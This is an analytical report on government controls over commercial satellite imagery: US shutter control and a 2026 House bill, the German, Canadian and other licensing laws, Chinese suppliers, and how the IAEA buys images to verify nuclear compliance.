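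Planet's daily survey is also hard to replace. A researcher can buy an image from Airbus for a few hundred dollars, but has to know where to look. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told the Columbia Journalism Review that Planet's frequent coverage had helped his team discover new stories as well as confirm ones they already knew about. An inspectorate searching for undeclared sites would have the same problem.

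Abdel-Ghani says the restrictions could harm work such as monitoring Iran's nuclear programme, assessing refugees' needs and investigating possible war crimes. These effects are harder to measure than the damage to US bases because nobody can know what researchers would have found in the withheld images.

### Whether Chinese sellers fill the gap

Kevin O'Connell, a former head of NOAA's Office of Space Commerce, which licenses US operators, argues that China can easily defeat the restrictions by supplying images of the same areas. Events in 2026 mostly support him. The Chinese company MizarVision published detailed images of US forces in the region before and during the war, and on 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite imagery to Iran.

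Other experts warn that US companies will lose business to Chinese rivals, but there is less evidence for this so far. The researchers who spoke to the Columbia Journalism Review had turned to European, South American and Asian satellites, often through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. In the short term, many of the lost sales probably went to companies in friendly countries. This would still hurt US operators and weaken Washington's influence over what customers can see.

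### The House Intelligence Committee's proposal

Congress is considering a firmer arrangement. On 20 July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its version of the annual bill that authorises US intelligence spending, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 9624. The committee's summary lists a measure to "enforce restrictions" that would stop remote sensing companies under contract with the US government from making "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" available to the public.

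News reports describe a more gradual process. According to Abdel-Ghani and NEWSru.co.il, the committee asked the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up a plan for regulating the companies. The two descriptions are compatible if the bill leaves the details to that plan. The operator ICEYE seems to have read the bill this way, since it is quoted in Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* as saying that the Director should give companies "a seat at the table" in designing the oversight process. Vantor said it was reviewing the bill. After committee approval, both chambers would still have to pass the bill and the President would have to sign it for it to become law.

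Payload concluded that the proposal would effectively end operators' ability to regulate themselves. It would also let the government restrict Tier 1 satellites, which are exempt from shutter control directives, because the committee's measure depends on whether a company has a government contract. An operator could escape the restrictions by giving up its government work, but few could afford to.

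The measure could have an advantage over the requests of 2026 if the plan set out which images count as sensitive and for how long, because customers would then know the rules in advance. The committee's summary does not define "sensitive imagery" or set any limit on area or duration.

An inspectorate's access would depend largely on what the final text means by "the public". If the term covers only images that anyone can view or buy, an operator might still be able to supply an inspectorate under a confidential contract. If it covers every customer outside the US government and its partners, both inspectorates and newspapers would lose access.

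## Do suppliers outside the United States escape government control?

Suppliers outside the United States can avoid US licensing, but most need a license from another government, and some of those governments have broader powers than the US government. Canada's foreign minister can order an operator to stop imaging and forbid anyone to reveal the order's contents. German companies must check every order for high-resolution images against lists of places and customers. A buyer still gains from having suppliers in several countries, because their governments do not all want to hide the same places. However, getting images that a rival state will accept is harder than finding another seller.

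### The laws compared

Germany, Canada, France and Japan all have laws on private imaging satellites. *Working with the Japanese new Remote Sensing Data Act* describes the Japanese law as similar to the other three and to US law. The laws share a purpose but give governments different powers.

| Country | What needs permission | Who decides | What the state can stop | Does the buyer's identity matter? |
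|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Satellites with a resolution of 2.5 m or finer (3 m for radar), and sensitive orders for their images | The seller applies a fixed test, and the export control office rules on sensitive orders | Mainly distribution | Yes: allied security agencies face fewer restrictions |
| Canada | Any satellite that can image the Earth | The foreign minister, or the defence minister for some orders | Collection and distribution | Yes: a licence can restrict sales by class of buyer |
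| France (2008 law as passed) | Activities above technical thresholds, which operators must declare | A government authority | Collection and distribution | The law sets no test for buyers |
| Japan | High-resolution instruments and the handling of certain data | The Prime Minister | Mainly distribution | Yes: some data handlers need a certificate |

Canada's law has the widest reach. Justice Canada's *Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2005) requires a licence for any satellite that can image the Earth's surface, however low its resolution. It also applies to Canadian citizens, permanent residents and companies when they operate abroad.

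The foreign minister can use the licence to control who receives images. Some sales may need the minister's advance approval, and others a binding contract that limits what the buyer passes on. An inspectorate might find such a contract hard to accept because its member states will want to see the evidence for its findings. The minister can also change these conditions at any time with immediate effect, and the operator then has at least 15 days to respond. US regulators gave up a similar power in 2020.

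Section 14 of the Act is Canada's version of shutter control. The foreign minister can order an operator to interrupt or restrict any operation that would harm Canada's international relations or conflict with its international obligations. The defence minister can do the same to protect the country or its armed forces. Either minister needs only "reasonable grounds" and can choose how long the order lasts. The section has no equivalent of the US guidance that a restriction should cover the smallest area for the shortest time.

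If the reasons for the order also justify secrecy, the minister can forbid everyone involved from disclosing its substance, except where the law or compliance with the order requires disclosure. A Canadian operator under such an order may therefore be barred from telling a customer why an image is late, whereas a US operator just doesn't have to explain the delay.

Canada developed these powers because of one satellite, Radarsat-2. Mann (2006) recounts in *Drafting Legislation to Regulate Commercial Remote Sensing Satellites* that the government announced a 20-point policy after the Canadian Space Agency and the company MDA proposed the jointly funded radar satellite, which MDA would operate. The policy reserved shutter control and priority access for the government. According to the website New Space Economy, an independent review in 2022 questioned how many of these older controls Canada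 should keep now that so many countries have commercial satellites. But as of June 2026, Parliament had not amended the Act since 2007.

An inspectorate that wanted the most sensitive Japanese satellite data might need a certificate from the Japanese government as well as a contract with the operator. Japan's *Act on Ensuring Appropriate Handling of Satellite Remote Sensing Data* (2016) licenses the use of imaging instruments and separately certifies people who handle satellite data. Sato (2017) notes that it also places duties on anyone who holds such data. The Prime Minister supervises the system and can order a holder to stop supplying particular data for a set period.

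France's 2008 Space Operations Act, which covers Airbus, requires companies that control imaging satellites or receive their data to declare this activity to the government if it exceeds certain technical thresholds. The government can restrict the activity at any time to protect national defence, foreign policy or France's international commitments. Even before this law, in 2001, France banned its main operator from selling Spot images of Afghanistan.

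India regulates its operators through its 2023 space policy. Private companies may run imaging satellites and sell the images at home and abroad, but they need authorisation from a government body called IN-SPACe.

These laws can overlap. Canada and the United States both regulate their own companies abroad, and Germany regulates anyone who controls a high-resolution imaging satellite from German territory. An operator may therefore need permission from two governments, either of which could delay an image. Germany avoids some of this duplication by exempting systems that another EU country has licensed under comparable rules.

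### One order under the German sensitivity check

Unusually, German law lets a buyer work out in advance whether an order will need government approval. The *Satellite Data Security Act* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007) applies to "high-grade" satellites. Under the *Verordnung zum Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2008), optical satellites count as high-grade if they have a resolution of 2.5 metres or finer. The thresholds are 3 metres for radar and 5 metres for thermal infrared.

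The company that first supplies the data to a customer must run a "sensitivity check" on every request and may not use its own judgement. Schneider and Stahl (2021), who both worked at the German Space Agency, explain in *National Data Security Policy for Space-Based Remote Sensing Systems* that the check uses only metadata, such as the place and time of the image, and not the image itself. Companies can therefore automate the check, and usually do.

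Suppose an inspectorate in Vienna orders a radar image of a large hall in Brazil from a German supplier, with a resolution of 1 metre and delivery the next day. The supplier must verify the inspectorate's identity and ask for the names and usual places of residence of the people who will handle the image. The supplier then works through the following questions, in the order of the ordinance.

1. Is the customer a German military or intelligence agency, or the federal government using its emergency priority? If so, the request is not sensitive and the check ends. The inspectorate is neither, so the check continues.
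2. Will the data go to a ground station in one of 22 listed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran? Stations that NATO, the EU, their member states or four other friendly countries operate are exempt. The supplier will receive this image in Germany, so the answer is no.
3. Does the image have a resolution of 2.5 metres or finer and show a listed territory? The list has 26 entries, including Ukraine, Iraq, Lebanon, and Israel with the Palestinian territories. Brazil is not on it, so the answer is again no.
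4. Is the image both fresh and very detailed, and is the customer missing from the list of approved recipients? "Fresh" means that the customer gets it less than five days after the satellite took it. "Very detailed" means a resolution of 1.2 metres or finer, or radar data that includes the phase of the returning waves, which analysts can use to measure small ground movements. The inspectorate's order meets all these conditions, so it is sensitive.
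5. Does the image come from a thermal infrared sensor, or from one that records a very large number of separate wavelengths? Such a request is always sensitive. This one is for ordinary radar data, but the fourth question has already settled the matter.

A request is sensitive if the answer to any question after the first is "yes". The third and fourth questions do not apply to images of Antarctica or the area around the North Pole.

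The approved recipients are the military, intelligence and police authorities of NATO, the EU and their member states, along with those of Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. People who buy on their behalf can also qualify. The list does not include the IAEA or any UN body. A national police force in a NATO country could therefore get the image of the Brazilian hall the next day without a permit, but the IAEA could not.

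The inspectorate could avoid the problem by waiting until the image is five days old. The delay would do little harm if the inspectorate were following construction, but it could cause inspectors to miss an attempt to move equipment out. Waiting would not help for a site in Ukraine, because the territory rule applies to images of any age. Nor would it help with thermal images, which an inspectorate might want in order to see whether a data centre's cooling system was running.

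### What happens to a sensitive order

If a request is sensitive, the supplier must apply in writing to the Federal Office of Economics and Export Control (BAFA) for a permit. The law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt requires BAFA to grant the permit unless the sale would endanger Germany's vital security interests, disturb the peaceful coexistence of nations or seriously harm Germany's foreign relations. BAFA is supposed to decide within a month. It can approve the sale, with or without restrictions, or refuse it.

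This decision is harder for the buyer to predict than the result of the check. Schneider and Stahl say that BAFA's criteria are internal and probably classified, and that it may consult federal ministries. They report that Germany refuses only a small share of applications, but give no figures. Approval could also take so long that the inspectorate might as well have waited five days for the image.

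For a regular customer, BAFA can issue a collective permit that lets the supplier fill repeated sensitive orders for up to three years. An inspectorate could ask its supplier to apply for one before the inspectorate needed an urgent image. But BAFA can revoke the permit, so the inspectorate would still depend on the German government's consent.

The check also creates a record of what the inspectorate is interested in. The supplier must keep details of each request for at least five years and let BAFA inspect them. BAFA can pass personal data and trade secrets to other authorities if it thinks this is necessary to protect Germany's security or foreign relations. Under certain conditions, it can also share them with Germany's foreign intelligence service. The supplier has to warn customers that officials may inspect the data. An inspectorate that ordered a German image of a suspected secret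 site should therefore assume that the German government could find out.

A company that fails to run the check properly can be fined up to €50,000. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rule in a way that could seriously endanger the interests the law protects can be sentenced to up to five years in prison.

BAFA can also temporarily stop a supplier from distributing images, or an operator from sending them to a particular ground station, to make the company meet its obligations. Unlike Canada's law, the Act contains no general power to ban collection. But in a war, an internal emergency or a crisis that endangers German forces abroad, operators must fill the federal government's image orders before all others. The government pays roughly the average market price. If it ordered enough images, other customers might get none.

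The check covers only the first sale. Schneider and Stahl note that it generally does not apply to resellers, although it may affect them indirectly. Once a supplier has lawfully sold an image, an inspectorate may be able to buy a copy without another check if the first buyer's contract allows resale.

### What the German lists leave out

The German list of sensitive territories does not cover the same places as the US government's request of April 2026. It omits Iran, Russia, China and all the Gulf states except Iraq. Under this law, a German supplier could sell an ordinary sharp image of a US base in Kuwait to almost any customer once the image was five days old, though sanctions or other export controls might still prevent the sale.

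Germany's lists of ground-station countries and sensitive territories do not change often. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Satellitendatensicherheitsverordnung* (2023) replaced them in October 2023. The previous amendment to the ordinance dated from July 2014. The economics ministry can change the lists without a vote in parliament if the defence, foreign and interior ministries agree, so it could act faster in a crisis.

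Planet Labs' *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland* (2026), a lobbying paper from the US operator's German subsidiary, argues that Germany should regulate only satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres or finer. It also proposes replacing the sensitivity check with a blacklist of customers the government considers a threat. Planet says that checking every image it delivers would be a disproportionate burden.

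Planet has a commercial interest in this reform, since it planned to open a satellite factory in Berlin in autumn 2026 and may want to license satellites in Europe. Its complaint about the number of checks also seems overstated, because software can do them quickly. The stronger objection is that the rules delay sales of images that customers can buy elsewhere. The US Tier 1 rules automatically exempt such images from shutter control, while German law only requires the ministry to consider the availability of comparable data abroad when it writes the ordinance.

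A blacklist would suit an inspectorate better than the current check, because the inspectorate could buy fresh images of any place unless Germany classified the inspectorate itself as a threat. However, Planet says a blacklist would fit easily into a Europe-wide system for restricting images in a crisis. If European governments adopted such a system, an inspectorate would gain less from using suppliers in several European countries.

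### Chinese and Russian suppliers

Outsiders know less about how China and Russia control their suppliers, but both governments have influence through ownership as well as regulation. A provincial government and a state research institute helped found Chang Guang, the Chinese company that runs the Jilin-1 satellites. Russia's main civilian imaging satellites belong to the state space corporation, Roscosmos. Either government could probably withhold an image without a formal order.

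It is clearer that these suppliers do not follow US restrictions. On 17 July 2026, Iranian missiles hit Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, killing three US soldiers and wounding four. In September, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained sharp images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) reports that the officials considered this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support for Iran had led to American deaths.

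Beijing rejected the allegation and asked for evidence. It also denied that Chinese companies supply such material to Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The US officials did not name the companies or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement.

The public evidence is incomplete. The officials were anonymous, and another White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit US targets. Iran also has its own satellites and human sources, and US officials say that it receives images from Russia. Still, within three days of the attack, Iran published pictures of the damaged base that were sharper than those the Wall Street Journal had been able to use in its analysis. US companies were restricting their images at the time, so even if the Chinese connection turns out to be wrong,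 the restrictions evidently failed to keep such images from Iran.

It is harder to tell how much control Beijing had over the sales. Ynetnews reports that Washington had spent months warning China about companies that supplied Iran. China may have been unwilling to stop them or may not have believed the claims. Images of a US base in Jordan do not threaten China, so the sales do not show that Chinese companies can sell whatever they like. A Chinese company would probably have far less freedom to sell images of a sensitive site in China.

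The United States can also use sanctions to make it harder to buy from foreign suppliers it doesn't license. In May it sanctioned three Chinese firms, Chang Guang, MizarVision and Earth Eye. According to Planet Labs, US firms may not do business with anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, so American resellers could not offer images from a listed supplier. An inspectorate based outside the United States might still be able to buy them, but its bank could refuse the payment, and its American staff or funders might object.

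### Did other suppliers withhold images in 2026?

There is no clear public evidence that European or Asian operators joined the US restrictions on images of the Middle East. Some sales continued, including sales of Airbus images of Iran.

A statement from Apollo Mapping, the American reseller that reported "no-go security zones" in October, suggests that the restrictions may have reached further. Apollo sells images from both Airbus and Vantor, but it told customers that sharp images of these zones "just cannot be delivered" and did not distinguish between suppliers. If Airbus had been selling normally throughout the region, Apollo could presumably have offered Airbus images when Vantor's were unavailable.

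This could mean that Airbus or the French government had imposed its own limits. But Apollo may have been referring mainly to US images, or, as an American company, it may have faced restrictions that a French reseller would not have faced. A European company can also choose to withhold images when no US licence requires it to, as Airbus apparently did with images of Gaza in 2023.

### Free images from Sentinel

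The European Union's Copernicus programme is the most accessible alternative to commercial images. Its Sentinel satellites photograph land areas regularly, and New Space Economy notes that most of the data are free and open to anyone. An inspectorate does not have to order images of a particular site, so no operator can refuse the request or put another customer first. The inspectorate can also download images of a large region without revealing which building it is interested in.

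The European Commission's *Delegierte Verordnung (EU) Nr. .../.. der Kommission vom 12.7.2013* (2013) set registration and licensing conditions for users of the Copernicus programme, then called GMES, and criteria for restricting their access to data. The EU therefore foresaw that it might have to withhold some images. It has less reason to do so than a commercial operator's government, because Sentinel images show so little detail.

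The optical satellites, called Sentinel-2, have a ground sample distance (GSD) of 10 metres at best. A hall 200 metres long and 100 metres wide fills about 200 pixels, so an analyst could see it appear and estimate when construction began. But a container-sized cooling unit covers less than a third of one pixel. Rows of units might change the colour of an area slightly, but an analyst could not count them.

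Sentinel-2 normally photographs a place about every five days, and clouds can make the gap much longer. Sentinel-1 carries radar, which can fill some of these gaps but lacks the detail of a sharp commercial radar image. Images from the US Landsat satellites are also free but coarser still, with a GSD of 30 metres in most wavelengths. An inspectorate can use images from these programmes to help decide where to look more closely, but most questions about the equipment at a site will require commercial images.

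### Sharpness and revisit

A buyer who loses access to US images can find equally sharp ones elsewhere. Planet Labs lists four foreign systems that take black-and-white images with a GSD of 30 centimetres: the French Pléiades Neo, the Israeli EROS C, and the Chinese Beijing-3N and Jilin-1. Vantor's best current images are about as sharp. Planet compiled the list to argue for looser German rules, but the product pages it cites are public.

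The number of images is harder to replace. Planet counts two satellites each for Pléiades Neo and EROS C and one for Beijing-3N. Together, these five satellites could not match the 15 chances a day to photograph some places that Vantor advertises. Jilin-1 has about 40 satellites, but not all of them reach 30-centimetre resolution. If sanctions prevented an inspectorate from using Jilin-1, the inspectorate would have to combine several small suppliers, each with its own contract and licensing state.

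The delay can make analysts less confident in their conclusions as well as slower to reach them. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully (*Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War*, 2026). Older images could still help to establish where a video was filmed or what a site normally looked like, but they could not confirm what had happened there in the past few days.

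Buying from a friendly government may not solve the problem either. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) considers whether Saudi Arabia's new defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan could reduce its dependence on US images. Turkey's Göktürk-1 satellite has a resolution of 0.7 metres and passes over Turkish territory about every two days. The Turkish air force also runs İMECE, which has a resolution finer than 1 metre. An inspectorate that relied on these satellites would still depend on a government for its images.

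### Proving that an image is genuine

An army can act on an image it has good reason to trust, even if nobody else believes it, but an inspectorate has to convince member states, including the one it accuses of breaking an agreement. It therefore needs to show where and when the satellite took the image and that nobody altered it later.

The Washington Post faced this problem with the Iranian images of damaged US bases. Kelevitch reports that its journalists worked out the locations of 128 images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. If an Iranian image showed that a large building had disappeared, they could look for the same change in a European image that Iran had no part in making.

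This check works well for large changes but not for small ones. If a forger removed a warehouse, it should still be visible in the Sentinel image, but a roof with two added cooling units might look the same as the original at 10-metre resolution. Nineteen of the Iranian images did not go through this check, so even a large collection of free images did not cover everything.

An inspectorate that bought an image directly would be in a better position than the Post, because it could keep the original file, the order and the operator's record of when the satellite passed. These would make it harder to alter the image unnoticed after delivery. They would be less useful if the accused state claimed that the operator had changed the image at its own government's request.

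### Getting a rival state to accept the evidence

A supplier's nationality matters most when the image shows a site in a rival country. China could dismiss a US company's image of a Chinese data centre by pointing out that the company depends on US government contracts. Washington could object to a Chinese company's image of a US site for similar reasons, especially if it had imposed sanctions on that company. Either objection might be unfair, but the inspectorate would still have to answer it.

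Matching images would be more convincing if they came from suppliers under rival governments. Suppose a US satellite and a Chinese satellite photographed a hall in a third country on the same day and both images showed 40 cooling units. Neither government could easily claim that the other had invented the units. The images would lose this advantage if the inspectorate had bought both through one reseller and could not establish where they came from.

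This approach is least reliable for sites in the United States or China. Each government has influence over companies that could photograph its own territory, and each has reason to distrust the other's companies. A French or Israeli supplier might be more acceptable to both, but a state that wanted to reject an image could cite France's or Israel's own alliances and security interests.

Sentinel images avoid some of these objections, because every state can download the same file and the EU does not choose individual sites at an inspectorate's request. They could help settle a dispute over whether a large hall existed on a certain date. To settle a dispute over how many cooling units stood beside it, the inspectorate would still need a sharper image from a supplier both sides would trust.

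## How do international inspectorates buy imagery, and what right have they to it?

No treaty gives international inspectorates a right to commercial satellite images. They buy them as any other customer does, and an operator may refuse their order or fill somebody else's first. The international rules on satellite imaging apply to governments. They require the licensing state to supervise the operator, and they let a state ask for images of its own territory. The IAEA has nevertheless used commercial images regularly since the early 2000s. In late March 2026 it was still getting new images of Iran while Planet was delaying the release of its own. There appears to be no public information on whether the US restrictions applied to the IAEA's orders.

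### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise its private operators, and makes the state answerable to other states for what its companies do in space.

The article creates duties between states and does not mention customers. It does not limit a state's reasons for restricting an operator, so a government that blocked a sale to the IAEA would not breach the article. The duty to supervise may encourage a government to intervene, since it will have to answer for the company's conduct. The treaty also has no court or complaints procedure that an inspectorate could use.

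Space law helps an inspectorate by allowing a satellite operator to photograph a suspected site without permission from the government that owns it. In UN negotiations in the 1970s and 1980s, some developing countries wanted states to have a veto over images of their own territory, but the principles the General Assembly adopted in 1986 do not include one. The inspectorate's legal difficulty is obtaining the image afterwards.

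### The sensed state's right to its own picture

Under Principle XII of those 1986 principles, a state is to have access to images of its territory as soon as they exist, without discrimination and at a reasonable cost. It is also to have access, on the same terms, to analysed information about its territory held by other states engaged in remote sensing.

A General Assembly resolution does not bind states by itself, and the principles define remote sensing as a way to manage natural resources, plan land use and protect the environment. An image bought to look for a weapons programme fits this definition poorly. In the United States, however, a similar right has legal force. The 1992 Act and § 960.8(c) of the licensing rule require every licensee to offer a government, on request and on reasonable terms, the unenhanced images it has collected of that government's territory.

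Neither provision helps an international body, which has no territory and is not a government. Suppose an inspectorate suspects that a new hall breaks an agreement. The government that built the hall can ask a US operator for its images of the site, and the operator must normally offer them. The inspectorate can only place an order, with no assurance that it will be filled. The government can pass on its copies to prove that it has kept the agreement or, if it has something to hide, use them to check how much an analyst would see and to learn that somebody has been photographing the hall.

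The right also covers only existing images, so neither a government nor an inspectorate could use it to make an operator take a new one.

Some agencies have applied the idea of equal access more widely. Onoda and Rama (2006), in *Satellite Data Dissemination Policy and International Security*, describe the European Space Agency's policy for its Envisat satellite, which opened the data to all interested users on non-discriminatory terms and cited the UN principles. France's distribution policy also reaffirmed the principles but allowed restrictions for national security. An inspectorate benefits from such policies, but the agencies that wrote them can change them.

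The IAEA has a slightly better claim on states than on companies. Article VIII of its founding Statute provides that each member "should" make available information that the member itself judges helpful to the agency. But this covers information that the government holds, and does not oblige the government to let a company sell imagery.

In the first US-Soviet arms control agreements, signed in 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the spy satellites that the other used to verify compliance. No comparable promise protects an order for commercial imagery. Shin, Bedenko and Podvig note in *Use of Satellite Imagery in Support of On-Site Inspections* that no arms control treaty has yet made commercial images a formal part of its verification system, although several international organisations use them.

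### Permission to use an image, but no right to get one

The IAEA's authority to use commercial satellite images grew out of its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light in the early 1990s. Iraq had run the programme alongside the facilities that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The agency's checks, known as safeguards, had concentrated on material that states declared. A group of experts advising the Director General then recommended, among other things, that the agency study whether commercial satellite images would be useful, affordable and acceptable to member states.

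In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign to give the agency more information and wider access. *IAEA Safeguards* (Andersson, 2000), a study for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, treats the protocol as the legal basis for using open sources to look for undeclared nuclear work. Open sources are materials anyone can obtain, such as news reports, scientific papers and commercial images.

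In practice the IAEA analyses satellite images of a state whether or not the state applies a protocol. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and the agency continued to analyse images of the country. It also uses imagery to watch North Korea, where it has no inspectors. This seems reasonable, since the agency needs a state's agreement to enter a building but not to look at a picture anyone can buy. Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, made much the same argument to the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

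A commercial image can help the IAEA make a specific, documented request for access, even if the state doesn't grant it. Before the bombing of June 2025, Iran stored uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, in tunnels at Isfahan. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board, analysts saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in commercial images. On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran about the traffic and asked to inspect the relevant parts of the complex. Iran replied the same day by repeating its previous position, and the agency did not get in.

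### Lent images and bought ones

In North Korea, the IAEA learnt the disadvantages of borrowed images. Jasani, Richter and colleagues, in *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, recount that the dispute began when IAEA laboratories examined plutonium North Korea had handed over. The country had declared a single campaign, in 1990, to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

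The IAEA wanted to visit two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. In February 1993, officials showed the agency's Board of Governors satellite images from US intelligence as evidence. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, complaining that the IAEA was acting on "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated.

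North Korea would probably have refused the inspection whatever the agency had shown. But the agency could not easily rebut the accusation, because it had not chosen the images and could not give others a way to check them. Jasani and colleagues argue that it could have supported its request with commercial images from the French SPOT satellites and from Russia. SPOT's best images then had a resolution of 10 metres, so they might have shown the buildings but little of what was happening around them.

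An inspectorate that borrows images can also lose access to them if the lender changes its mind. Ukraine lost access to images through a US government portal for six days in 2025, during a dispute about other matters. The table compares the ways an inspectorate can obtain images.

| How the inspectorate gets the image | Who chooses the place and date | Who can stop the supply | What the accused state may object |
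|---|---|---|---|
| A state lends it | The state, mostly | The state, at any time | The lender chose or altered the picture |
| It buys a new image | The inspectorate | The operator or its licensing state | The operator depends on its government |
| It buys from an archive | The inspectorate, among images others have ordered | The same | The same |
| A company donates it | The company, or both together | The company | The company has an interest in the dispute |
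| It downloads a free image | A fixed programme | The agency that runs the programme | The image is too coarse to settle the question |

Buying imagery also lets the IAEA say openly where its evidence came from when it writes to a government or reports to its board, and a sceptical member state can usually order the same picture. In its June report on Iran, the agency attributed each satellite observation to "commercially-available satellite imagery".

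### How the IAEA built its own unit

The IAEA first asked its members for help in reading commercial images, and Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United States were among those that agreed. It therefore relied on other governments' analysts to interpret its evidence. In 2001 it set up its own Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit to provide what Pabian (2016), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, calls an independent capability. Onoda and Rama date the agency's imagery laboratory to 2002.

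The unit relied on extra contributions until it received money from the agency's regular budget in 2004 and 2005. Until then, a donor could in principle have ended its purchases by not renewing a grant. Member states also fund the regular budget, but they vote on it as a whole and pay fixed shares, so no single government can easily use it to stop the agency from buying pictures of one place.

It is unclear what the IAEA now spends on images or how many it buys in a normal year, but Andersson's blueprint indicates the scale planners had in mind. In its main version, four experts would handle several hundred images and complete three dossiers a week for about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $10,000 per dossier, including staff and equipment. A version with three experts would cost $0.9 million a year, and one with five would cost $1.7 million.

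Images have since become much cheaper. A reseller charges $300 for the smallest order of a new 50 cm image, so 500 of them would cost $150,000, a tenth of Andersson's annual budget without adjusting for inflation. The sharpest images and priority orders cost more, but cost now seems unlikely to stop the IAEA from watching a few important sites, though it could still prevent the agency from watching every nuclear site in the world each day.

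*Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) gives one count of the images the safeguards department acquired of Japanese nuclear sites after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The department began collecting them that afternoon and had 157 by the end of May. Of these, 130 were donated through a scheme called the Crisis Event Service, so the agency may have paid for the other 27. Companies had good reason to be generous in an emergency, and Japan had no reason to object. An inspectorate should not expect the same response when it wants pictures of a site that a powerful government is trying to hide.

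### What it buys, and from whom

IAEA analysts use images to check what states have declared, plan inspections, follow changes at known sites and look for undeclared ones. For North Korea, they also keep an up-to-date plan of what inspectors should do if the country ever readmits them.

In *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (2021), Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, who are agency staff, describe the products they need. They consider Ikonos the first commercial satellite sharp enough for safeguards. Images with a resolution finer than half a metre let analysts measure the height and volume of objects and distinguish cars, shipping containers and casks of nuclear material. Coarser daily images from Planet let them follow activity at selected places.

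The department also uses radar, both to see through cloud and to find changes on the ground. By comparing two radar images taken from almost the same position, analysts can detect the ground sinking by centimetres, which may reveal digging below. A similar comparison can show whether anyone has disturbed a yard full of casks. In 2021 thermal images were still so coarse that the agency could use them only for large industrial facilities.

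These techniques make suppliers harder to replace than their image resolution alone would suggest. If an operator stops selling ordinary optical images, an analyst can still count buildings using another company's. A radar comparison needs matching images from one satellite or a closely coordinated group. If the supplier drops out, its replacement's images cannot be paired with the old ones, and the analyst has to start a new series. Lafitte and colleagues also praise the short-wave infrared images from WorldView-3, a US satellite, which record eight bands and help to identify minerals at mines. An analyst who lost access to these might not find an equivalent elsewhere.

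The paper does not list contracts, but its picture credits and text suggest that the agency's sources include Vantor (then Maxar) and Planet from the United States, Airbus, South Korea's SI Imaging Services, Italy's e-GEOS and Finland's ICEYE. The analysts also use free Sentinel and Landsat images. Having six commercial sources in five countries should protect the agency against a decision by one company, and to some extent against a decision by one government. But the other four countries are all US allies, so a state that distrusts Washington could make the same objection to most of these suppliers.

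More recently, the IAEA has moved towards services it can search itself. In 2025 it told its member states that it was using online streaming of images, radar satellites and satellites that often pass over the same place, and that its analysts could choose images directly from a provider's online catalogue. This is faster than asking a salesperson what is available, but analysts who only view an image on the provider's system may have no copy if the provider withdraws it.

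### What an order gives away

An operator that receives an order for a new image learns which building the IAEA is interested in, and roughly when. A government that learnt of the order could warn an ally or move something. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose confidential information but does not bind an operator.

The people who planned the unit saw this risk. Andersson's blueprint has a section on "confidentiality in image coverage", next to one on preventing anyone from manipulating the pictures. The IAEA's public reports don't make clear how it handles the risk today, and it may have good reason to withhold the details.

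The agency's newer ways of buying probably reveal slightly less about what it is studying. When an analyst picks an image from a catalogue, the satellite has already taken it for another customer or as part of a routine survey, so the purchase doesn't change what the satellite does. The operator can still record which file the analyst opened. A subscription to images of a whole region reveals less, because the agency can download hundreds of pictures and study only one. A purchase from a German supplier may reveal more, because German law requires the supplier to record the request and show it to officials who ask.

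The best protection is to order so many images that no single order stands out. The IAEA can do this for known nuclear sites, which it is expected to watch anyway. An order for an isolated warehouse with no known nuclear link would be much more revealing, and undeclared work is most likely at such places.

### What the early studies expected

Jasani and colleagues began their work in 1994 under British and German programmes to support the IAEA. They tested optical and radar images of nuclear sites in countries including Iraq, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea, Russia and Britain, and concluded that verification from commercial satellites was becoming possible. In their introduction, they describe commercial data as "generally available without restrictions".

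This was broadly true of the coarse images then on sale, but optimistic about later ones. The sharper US satellites anticipated in the study already had licences with a shutter control condition. A newspaper photograph of one of the study's own test sites, the Israeli reactor at Dimona, had prompted Congress to limit sharp images of Israel.

The same introduction was more cautious about relying on one seller. Until shortly before the study, only France and the United States had actively sold satellite images, though India, Japan and Russia had since joined them. The introduction quoted Blix's view that the IAEA should get its images from "several sources or from an international satellite agency". States have never set up such a satellite agency for the IAEA, so it has had to rely on several sources.

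Andersson saw suppliers mainly as a question of price and service. The blueprint recommended a "full service" arrangement, in which one or more suppliers would take on the responsibility and risk of delivering the best possible images of a chosen facility. Its summary of findings does not mention shutter control. A supplier can reasonably take on the risk of cloud by trying again at its own expense, but not the risk that its government will stop the sale, because a refund would not replace the images of the site on that day.

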